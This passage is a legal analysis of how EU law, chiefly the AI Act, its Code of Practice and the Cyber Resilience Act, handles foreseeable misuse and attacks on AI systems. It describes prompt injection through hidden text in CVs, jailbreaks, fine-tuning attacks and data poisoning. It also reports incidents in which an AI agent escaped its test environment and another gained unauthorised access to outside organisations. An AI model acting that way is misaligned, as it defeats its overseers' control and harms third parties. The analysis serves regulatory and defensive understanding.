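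The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by making cybersecurity a condition of sale for most products with digital elements. It applies to products whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network (European Union, *CRA regulation*, 2024). It excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device and vehicle-safety rules, and products certified under its aviation rules. A manufacturer must assess cybersecurity risks and design the product accordingly, whether or not an attack has ever harmed anyone.

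The Act (European Union, 2024) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour "or interaction with other systems". The last phrase goes beyond Guide 51 because it allows the cause to be another machine. Manufacturers must tell users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant cybersecurity risks, but their duty to protect a product from attack doesn't depend on whether the attack counts as misuse.

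Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers' reporting duty began earlier, on 11 September 2026, according to the Act's recitals. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe security incident has occurred. These reports may eventually provide better figures on past attacks, though only for attacks that somebody notices. Authorities can act against a product that meets all the Act's requirements if it presents both a significant cybersecurity risk and another risk, such as one to people's health or safety.

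### What can fall between two teams

Assessing safety and security separately is safe only if each team knows what the other is leaving it to handle. IEC's report on combining its safety and security standards, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC, 2019), distinguishes a safety domain from a security domain, and has one clause on foreseeable misuse and another on preventing malevolent and unauthorised actions. It also uses the term "security environment" for an area where all the relevant security measures are in place and effective. Safety engineers can then work without redoing the security analysis.

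The arrangement is sensible, but it depends on somebody else having done that analysis properly. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for industrial communications, states this reliance explicitly in a specification on functional safety. The specification contains no measures against malevolent attack, and the Foundation's compliance tests leave out security because the Foundation assumes that the underlying technology already provides enough. A product can pass those tests even if the assumption is false for the factory where it is used.

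Deliberate acts by authorised users are the easiest to miss when separate teams assess safety and security. Suppose a shift supervisor at a chemical plant is allowed to bypass an automatic shutdown during maintenance, but one night bypasses it while the plant is running to avoid losing a batch. The safety team assumed that bypasses happen only during maintenance and left any others to access control. The security team checked that only supervisors can log in and that the system records each bypass. Both teams did what they set out to do, but neither assessed the danger of a supervisor bypassing the shutdown while the plant is running.

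Security standards do have a term, "inside attack", for some of this behaviour. In the 2019 report, IEC defines it as an attack by somebody who is authorised to access a system but uses it in a way that those who granted access did not approve. An attack must also be a deliberate attempt to evade security and violate the system's security policy, so the definition helps only if the policy states what authorised people may not do. If the plant's policy only lists who may log in, the supervisor hasn't violated it.

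Physical interference can be missed in the same way. IEC's security specification for machine control systems, *Security aspects related to functional safety of safety-related control systems* (2023), concentrates on intentional malicious actions but excludes physical bypassing and intentional hardware changes, such as rewiring. The ordinary machinery standards cover an operator who bypasses a guard with a piece of wire, but it is much less clear that they cover a skilled technician who rewires a control cabinet to hurt a colleague. The security specification doesn't cover that technician.

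One way to close these gaps, which Ladkin suggests, is for the security analysis to start from the hazards the safety team has found and look for ways somebody could cause each one. This gives both teams the same list, and it should show that a bypassed shutdown is dangerous whoever bypasses it. But Ladkin limits the search to malicious action, which would leave out the supervisor saving a batch and the driver with the substitute hand. The teams would do better to ask who could cause each hazard on purpose, for any reason and with any level of permission, and make one named person responsible for each answer. For the chemical plant, that person might have the control system block a bypass unless the plant is already shut down.

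## What must the provider of a high-risk AI system anticipate under the EU AI Act?

The provider of a high-risk AI system must anticipate foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse, and make the system resilient against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities. The AI Act covers misuse mainly in Article 9, on risk management, and attack in Article 15, on cybersecurity. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the risk assessment under Article 9 must also cover attack, but the better reading is that it must. None of these duties applies before December 2027.

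### Which systems are high-risk?

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. It is also generally high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. A provider can exempt an Annex III system by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

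If a company sells a system that reads and ranks job applications, the system is high-risk because its purpose is recruitment. The Act calls the company the provider and the employer who uses the system the deployer. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because somebody could ask it to rank applicants, though an employer who uses it that way may become a provider. The Act sets separate duties for providers of the general-purpose models behind such chatbots.

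In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also amended the machinery rules, narrowed the product category. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery has largely left the Act's high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery Regulation.

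The amendment also postponed the duties, which were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The amendment did not change the requirements in Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15.

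### How does the Act define misuse?

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in much the same way as Guide 51, with a few changes.

| Guide 51 | AI Act | Practical difference |
|---|---|---|
| "not intended by the supplier" | "not in accordance with its intended purpose" | Advertising helps to determine the purpose |
| "can result" | "may result" | None |
| "readily predictable human behaviour" | "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" | Possibly wider |
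| No equivalent | "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems" | Another machine can cause the misuse |

The intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider therefore can't define the purpose narrowly in the manual and advertise something broader. If the provider of the ranking system tells recruiters in the manual to read every application, but promises automatic rejection of unsuitable candidates in the brochure, automatic rejection is arguably an intended use.

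Recital 65 explains the Act's term, "reasonably foreseeable", by referring to "readily predictable human behaviour", which is Guide 51's phrase. This suggests that the legislators saw little difference between the two tests. Without the recital, the Act's term could be read more broadly, because it is closer to the language of negligence law and could include behaviour that a careful provider would discover only through research, while "readily predictable" suggests behaviour that a designer can foresee without much effort. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but don't create duties themselves.

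The reference to other systems in Article 3(13) matters more. Suppose an employer connects the ranking system to an AI assistant that handles email, and the assistant treats a low rank as a decision and sends rejections before anyone has read the applications. This would be misuse even though no recruiter chose to ignore the instructions, and the provider would have to consider it if such connections were foreseeable.

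The definition makes no exception for unlawful or bad-faith behaviour, unlike the 2021 guidance from CEN and CENELEC. Such an exception would let providers ignore almost all deliberate misuse by their own customers, because Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use, and an employer who knowingly departs from them usually breaks the law. The 2026 amendment also supports a broad reading. In a new ban on certain image-generating systems, the European Union counts foreseeable circumvention of safeguards as a kind of foreseeable misuse.

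### What does Article 9 require?

Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. It has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
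3. Evaluate any other risks that come to light from monitoring after sale.
4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks from the first step.

For the ranking system, the provider might find in the first step that the model gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, which would put many women at a disadvantage. In the second, the provider would consider what happens if busy recruiters reject everyone below a certain score. In the third, the provider might learn from complaints that some applicants are improving their rankings dishonestly.

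The second step covers misuse, but the measures in the fourth address only the risks from the first, which concerns intended use. Read literally, the steps would require a provider to estimate the risks of misuse but not to reduce them. The legislators can't have meant that, because Article 9(5) calls for measures against risks that the provider has identified and evaluated under the whole procedure, and recital 65 expects providers to mitigate the risks of foreseeable misuse.

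The Act's order of measures is close to Guide 51's. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider of the ranking system could remove the button that rejects applicants in bulk, make recruiters open each application before deciding, and explain why in the manual.

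Recital 65 weakens the priority of design by saying that providers shouldn't have to give a system specific additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider it. Training is an important design measure because it is one of the main ways to change how a model behaves. The exception matters little for the bulk-rejection button, which the provider can remove without retraining. It matters more where the misuse consists of asking the model for something, because changing the interface doesn't change how the model answers.

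Article 9(3) limits the whole Article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. The scope of the assessment therefore depends on the available remedies, as it does for abnormal use of medical devices. In practice, the limit probably excludes little, since a warning will reduce most kinds of misuse at least slightly. But it could have a perverse effect in the most serious cases. A severe risk that nobody can reasonably reduce is a strong reason not to sell a system, yet a provider might claim that Article 9(3) lets it leave that risk out of the system's total risk.

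### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be acceptable. The Act gives no threshold for acceptable risk, so it matters a lot how far the provider has to reduce risk before it can stop.

The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable because it left no room to consider cost. The Commission took the phrase from EU medical-device law but left out that law's definition, which requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

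A strict reading had already caused problems in medical device regulation. In 2010 the Commission objected to a version of ISO 14971 that allowed manufacturers to weigh costs, and the European version later ruled out economic considerations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that an industry group for the bodies that certify devices then complained that it was unclear when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document, so companies still considered cost but regulators had more difficulty seeing their reasoning.

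They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. The final Act includes only part of this approach. Article 9(3) limits the assessment to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate, but Article 9(5) still requires design measures as far as "technically feasible", without mentioning cost.

Their criticism applies more strongly to attack than to ordinary misuse. A provider can always add another filter or run another test against someone who is searching for weaknesses, so a duty to do everything feasible has no obvious limit.

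### What must instructions and human oversight cover?

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider of the ranking system would have to warn employers that rejecting applicants by score alone could discriminate against some of them. Deployers have a legal duty to follow the instructions, so the warning also helps a regulator establish that an employer who ignored it broke the law.

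The instructions must also cover security. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists information about a system's robustness and cybersecurity, and their limitations, among the Act's requirements. The provider has to state what level of protection it has tested and what could reduce that protection.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The people overseeing the system must be able to notice unexpected performance, override an output and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

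Oversight is a good safeguard against misuse unless the overseer is deliberately misusing the system. If the recruiter overseeing a system decides to exclude older applicants, their ability to override its rankings won't help. The provider would need a measure that involves someone else, such as a log that the employer's legal department reviews.

### Who counts as an attacker under Article 15?

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of problem:

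- **Data poisoning:** somebody manipulates the data that the provider uses to train the model.
- **Model poisoning:** somebody manipulates a ready-made component that the provider uses in training.
- **Adversarial examples or model evasion:** somebody designs an input to make the model err.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** somebody extracts secret information, such as training data.
- **Model flaws:** the model has weaknesses of its own, which an attacker may exploit.

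Unlike the Machinery Regulation's rule on control systems, the duty has no foreseeability test, so a provider can't defend a weak system just by arguing that nobody could have expected the attack. However, the technical solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

Like the machinery Regulation, the Act doesn't define third parties. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised" in Article 15(5) means not allowed to access the system or not allowed to alter its outputs. Suppose job applicants put white text on the white background of their CVs, telling the model to rank them first. They are allowed to submit a CV but not to direct the ranking, so they are unauthorised only in the second sense. That sense fits the sentence better, because Article 15(5) is about attempts to alter outputs and performance.

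Recital 76 of the Act refers to "malicious third parties". An applicant who tricks the system to get a job may not be malicious in the usual sense, but reading the term to exclude such people would undermine the rule. Other applicants suffer the same harm whether that person wants to be hired or to sabotage the employer.

Attacks by an employer's own staff are harder to bring under Article 15. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads the article broadly, so that a robust system is one that keeps working as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. That is a sensible design aim, but the main sentence of Article 15(5) covers only unauthorised third parties, and the separate rule on robustness in Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. The five problems listed in Article 15(5) give the broad reading more support, since an adversarial input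 can cause a model to make a mistake no matter who supplies it.

### Does Article 9 cover attack as well?

Articles 9 and 15(5) can reasonably be read as covering separate subjects. Article 9 refers to intended use and foreseeable misuse, and someone who poisons training data isn't using the system in any ordinary sense. Article 15(5) specifically addresses attack, which would be less necessary if Article 9 already covered it. The Omnibus also suggests that cybersecurity is a separate subject, because under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

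The case for overlap is stronger. The first step of Article 9 covers the known and foreseeable risks that a system can pose in intended use, whatever their cause. For example, a hidden instruction in a CV may distort the result even when a recruiter uses the ranking system as the manual prescribes. The third step covers other risks that emerge after sale, and it doesn't exclude those that involve an attacker. The Act's definition of risk, which matches Guide 51's, doesn't exclude malice either.

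Article 15(5) also depends on a risk assessment, because the provider can't choose measures "appropriate to" the risks without assessing them. Article 9 sets out how to do this, and Article 8 requires providers to take the Article 9 risk management system into account when they meet the other requirements, including cybersecurity.

Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, reads Article 9 as a backup to the Act's other requirements. A provider that meets them all will still be left with some risks, which Article 9 requires it to identify and reduce to an acceptable level. On that view, the provider has to assess any risk of attack that remains after it has met Article 15. Schuett analysed the 2021 proposal, in which the first step of risk management covered all known and foreseeable risks of a system and didn't mention its intended purpose. The final wording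 is narrower, but the argument still applies to attacks that cause harm during intended use. Schuett also includes misuse among the risks of AI and treats "malicious use" as another name for it. That reflects how AI policy researchers use the word, so it is weak evidence about what Article 3(13) means.

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, also supports the overlap. Jugel's presentation for the Office, *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, describes a high-risk system that isn't cybersecure as "by definition, not safe" under the Act. It also places cybersecurity risks within the provider's risk management and quality management systems, which suggests that an insecure system may breach more than Article 15. An official's slides don't bind a court, but they do indicate what providers should expect from the regulator.

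The table applies this reading to four ways in which somebody could cause harm through the ranking system.

| Act | Article 9 | Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter rejects low-ranked applicants unread to save time | Covered as foreseeable misuse | Not covered |
| A recruiter deliberately uses the system to exclude older applicants | Covered as misuse, if foreseeable | Probably not covered, because the recruiter is an authorised user |
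| An applicant hides an instruction to the model in a CV | Covered as a foreseeable risk of intended use | Probably covered |
| A stranger poisons the training data | Covered, if the risk is foreseeable | Covered |

A strict good-faith test would exclude the recruiter who discriminates on purpose, and security engineers might also overlook this person. Of the Act's two provisions, probably only Article 9 covers this recruiter. The same difficulty arises with anyone who deliberately misuses an AI system they are allowed to use, including most people who jailbreak one.

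The hidden instruction shows why the overlap matters. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the employer interviews the 20 ranked highest. If eight applicants hide an instruction and it works for four of them, those four take places among the 20, and up to four honest applicants lose an interview. A security test would measure how often the trick succeeds. To decide whether the result is acceptable, the provider also has to consider the effect on the other applicants, which falls under Article 9.

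A provider that complies through the Cyber Resilience Act could overlook this problem. That route satisfies only the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so on the broader reading the provider must still assess the effects of an attack under Article 9. Recital 77, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes in its guidance for providers, partly addresses this by calling for the cybersecurity assessment to consider risks to fundamental rights where relevant.

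### What do the draft standards add?

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the Act. *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) covers the process in Article 9, and *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026) covers the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5). Both drafts went out for comment in May 2026 and could still change.

The risk management draft repeats the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse and adds two notes. Under these notes, misuse includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users and "can be intentional or unintentional". A user is anyone who interacts with the system while it is in operation, whether or not they have permission. The draft definition does not mention lawfulness or good faith, so the AI committee's approach is broader than that of the 2021 guidance.

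The same draft connects attacks to risk management through its definition of a hazard. According to the notes, cyber threats can cause hazards and can be hazards themselves. A provider that follows the draft therefore can't leave attacks out of its list of hazards just because a different standard covers cybersecurity. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but neither the draft nor the Act specifies a level, so in most cases providers will judge their systems by criteria they wrote themselves.

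Providers use the cybersecurity draft to find vulnerabilities and threats specific to AI, then feed the results into their overall risk management process; the draft does not set up a separate one. It is meant to protect against unauthorised third parties, "taking into account" foreseeable misuse. CEN-CENELEC acknowledge that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. They let a provider use other measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies those measures in the technical documentation.

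The definitions in this draft are less strict about who the attacker is. An attack includes any attempt to make unauthorised use of an asset. In a direct prompt injection, an attacker gives the system instructions meant to make it behave contrary to its intended use. In an indirect one, the attacker hides the instructions in material the system will process later, as the applicant does with the CV. A note contrasts the indirect version with instructions "the user" provides during the interaction, which implies that a user can be the attacker. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's focus on unauthorised third parties, unless a user can become such a party by writing a certain kind of input.

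The cybersecurity draft covers language models only briefly. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning and most of the other problems in Article 15(5). One clause of about a page covers the threats related to generative models, including large language models.

The two drafts also differ in whose losses they cover. In a note to the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC associate risk with threats that could "cause harm to an organization". The risk management draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and isn't intended for risks that organisations face. For the ranking system, a security team might rate a hidden instruction as minor because it does the employer very little harm. Somebody then has to work out how it affects the applicants who lost an interview, much as a medical-device manufacturer has to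 work out how an open network port could lead to an overdose.

Neither standard will be ready before 2027. The planned publication dates are 12 January 2027 for prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, and 30 March 2027 for prEN 18228, on risk management. The German comment period for prEN 18282 ended on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November 2026 as the end of the period for prEN 18228. A related standard on quality management is further ahead, and CEN-CENELEC closed the vote on it in June 2026.

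To save time, CEN and CENELEC have taken the unusual step of letting an AI standard skip its formal vote if the comment stage produces a positive result (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They then leave the comments for the next version. If this standard skips the vote, objections to the notes on intentional misuse or to the short clause on language models may not affect the first edition.

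If the risk management standard appears on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have about eight months to apply it before their duties begin. They will get a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited the standard. Until then, a provider must work out how Articles 9 and 15 relate to each other and be ready to defend its interpretation to a regulator.

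## When must AI providers guard against users' deliberate misuse?

Two parts of the EU AI Act that already apply treat deliberate misuse by users as a central hazard. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce certain large-scale risks, including those from intentional misuse. Since 2 December 2026, providers have also had to prevent their AI systems from readily producing sexual images of real people without their consent. The duties for high-risk systems under Articles 9 and 15(5) do not apply yet.

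### What is a general-purpose model with systemic risk?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of tasks competently and be built into many different products. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which reproduces Article 55 of the Act, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and security. Foreseeability here concerns the model's effects, whereas in Guide 51 it concerns people's behaviour.

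The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (a number that the model learns) and each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of training data would therefore just pass the threshold:

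6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The article mentions neither intended purpose nor foreseeable misuse, so a provider can't exclude a use from these duties just because its instructions forbid it.

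The European Commission's *Recital 110* calls for attention to "potential intentional misuse" and lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. Its examples include models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, or to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A good-faith test would make little sense here, because few people who want help with a biological weapon are acting in good faith, and a provider that considered only those few would leave most of the risk out of its assessment.

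### How does the Code of Practice deal with malicious users?

Most of the practical detail on Article 55 is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary, but until a harmonised standard exists, a provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means.

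For every model, a signatory must consider four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. For cyberattacks, the process might work like this:

1. The signatory writes a scenario in which a criminal group with modest skills uses the model to attack hospitals. It considers how many such groups exist, what they can do, what motivates them, and how easily they could remove the model's safeguards.
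2. Testers measure how much the model could help. They must be at least as good at drawing out its capabilities as the criminals in the scenario, and they may need a version with few safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer doesn't reveal what it can do.
3. The signatory estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in categories such as "moderate".
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set and justified itself. It must include a safety margin that allows for people circumventing the safeguards.
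5. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

Suppose the signatory estimates that 200 groups a year will seriously try to use the model in this way, that one in ten will get past the safeguards, and that one in fifty of those will go on to disable a hospital. The expected number of successful attacks is:

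200 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year

If someone then publishes a jailbreak that works for nine groups in ten, the figure rises to 3.6, although neither the model nor the number of criminals has changed. A safety margin that doubled the original estimate would still fall far short of that. The inputs would also be little better than guesses, for the same reasons that security engineers avoid such estimates. The Code lets signatories use broad categories, which makes the uncertainty easier to express but does not reduce it.

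### How does the Code separate jailbreaking from theft?

The Code names jailbreaking twice. Under Measure 5.1, safety mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to weaken its safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their mitigations under the same kinds of pressure, to the extent that their case for accepting the risk depends on those mitigations. Signatories must consider whether people have already circumvented a safeguard and how likely it is to become less effective.

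Signatories must also monitor the model after release, even if it passed its tests beforehand. Suggested methods include watching public forums, paying people who report weaknesses, and collecting information about breaches of the usage rules.

Theft of the model comes under a separate commitment on security.

| | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adversary | A user who wants dangerous help from the model | A thief or disloyal employee who wants the model itself |
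| Examples | Refusal training, filters, access limited to vetted users | Encryption, access controls, background checks |
| Required strength | Appropriate to the risk and "sufficiently robust" | Enough to stop the adversaries in the signatory's security goal |
| Duration | The model's whole life | Until the signatory publishes or securely deletes the parameters |

The Code is much more specific about thieves than about jailbreakers. Signatories must plan for theft by outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code has no similar benchmark for jailbreakers, so signatories have to derive one from their own scenarios. Two companies with similar models could therefore test against very different adversaries and both believe their safeguards were robust enough.

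The two kinds of protection still depend on each other. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the company's filters and train away its refusals. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a criminal would gain little by stealing it. The safeguards commitment has no such general exemption.

### Who has signed, and what enforcement has begun?

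The Commission's list of signatories to the Code in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55.

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

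The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes two incidents that prompted them. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Both concern the models' own actions, so they are unlikely to settle how well a safeguard must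 withstand a hostile customer. But the Commission also asked how the companies monitor the use of their models, which is directly relevant to misuse.

### What led to the nudification ban?

"Nudification" means using AI to make a realistic nude or sexual image of a real person, often from an ordinary photograph. Early in 2026, users of Grok on the social network X generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Many users didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok produced the images in response to plain requests.

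The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on nudification apps. The Council, which represents the member states, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Negotiators reached a political agreement in May, and the ban became law as part of the Digital Omnibus in July. It has applied since 2 December, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

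The European Union set out the ban in two new points of Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts" or that person in sexually explicit activities. The person's consent makes the material lawful only if it is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law recognises a defence, such as for police work or testing whether a system complies.

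For providers, Article 5(1a) limits both points to two cases:

- **Purpose.** The provider intends the system to produce the prohibited material.
- **Inadequate safeguards.** The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

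In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That describes the first case well, but a general image generator remains lawful if its safeguards are good enough.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times reported that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. Such gaps should matter less for a chatbot like Grok, because the AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

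### Is a provider in breach when users get round its safeguards?

A provider can breach the ban even if the user acted in bad faith and broke the provider's rules. But one successful jailbreak isn't enough to prove a breach. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification.

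Suppose a prompt that defeats an image generator's safeguards circulates on a forum, works for anyone who copies it, and still works months after people report it. The provider is probably in breach, because the outcome is reproducible and the provider has failed to correct it. If instead a researcher spends weeks finding a trick that works once in a thousand attempts, and the provider blocks it promptly, the provider has a good defence.

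Article 5 requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital also accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. The recital probably better reflects what the legislators expected, since no known safeguard stops every jailbreak. But a recital can't override the article, and a safeguard that fails for one user in ten would be hard to call reliable under either text.

Recital 12 also lists refusal training as a possible safeguard, along with filters, abuse detection and cleaning the training data. Recital 65 is more lenient about training for high-risk systems.

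A deployer who uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material also breaches the ban, including one who circumvents the system's safeguards. However, the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A private individual who jailbreaks an image generator at home may face criminal charges but probably doesn't breach this ban, so the provider may be the only party it covers. Under the 2021 guidance from CEN and CENELEC, the manufacturer could generally have ignored such behaviour because the user acted in bad faith.

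### Starting from the harm

Guide 51 starts from a product's intended use. This works well for a chest of drawers, which has one main use. A general-purpose model has so many legitimate uses that a list of predictable misuses would be almost endless, and a request for dangerous help may look much like a student's question.

Under the Code and the ban, the provider starts from a severe harm, then asks how somebody could use the model to cause it and whether the safeguards would stop a person who was trying. This includes hostile users from the beginning, so the provider doesn't first have to decide whether their behaviour counts as misuse. The Code also lists ordinary misuse among its possible risk sources, as "inappropriate use of the model", such as relying on it for tasks beyond its abilities, but this comes last among thirteen contextual factors.

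This method can miss harms that are not on the list. Non-consensual sexual images are not among the Code's four compulsory risks. The Code mentions them as an example to consider when looking for other risks, but covers them only if the risk is systemic. A signatory could therefore have followed the Code carefully without making these images a priority. Guide 51's procedure might have done better, because an assessor who asked how people would use a photo-editing tool on a social network could hardly have overlooked them.

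### Are these duties too demanding?

As with the high-risk rules, one objection is that the duty has no clear limit, since neither "sufficiently robust" nor "reasonable and adequate" sets a numerical target. In comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported the ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Stronger filters can also block a doctor's medical images or a biologist's legitimate question.

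The legislators addressed the fear of an endless duty by requiring only proportionate safeguards. Under Recital 14, providers of systems not intended for prohibited material need only reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Code asks signatories to make the risk acceptable, but not to eliminate it, and encourages targeted methods that preserve beneficial capabilities. This largely answers the fear, but a provider still can't know in advance whether a regulator will agree that it has done enough. The state of the art also changes, so safeguards that were adequate last year may not be adequate now.

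The Code's drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The Future of Life Institute's copy includes their warning that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, face a harder problem because they can't monitor private copies, block a hostile user or update a safeguard on somebody else's computer. The ban makes some allowance for this. Recital 12 calls for corrective measures only where they are reasonable for the system, and specifically mentions open-source releases. The limit on "significant technical modification" should also protect a developer whose model becomes dangerous only after extensive retraining.

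The Code is stricter because it explicitly requires safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks. Signatories must account for their release strategy, and an open-weight developer can't rely on filters that run on its own servers. It may have to remove dangerous material from the training data or delay publishing the weights. That burden seems justified for a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, because the developer can't recall copies once the weights are published.

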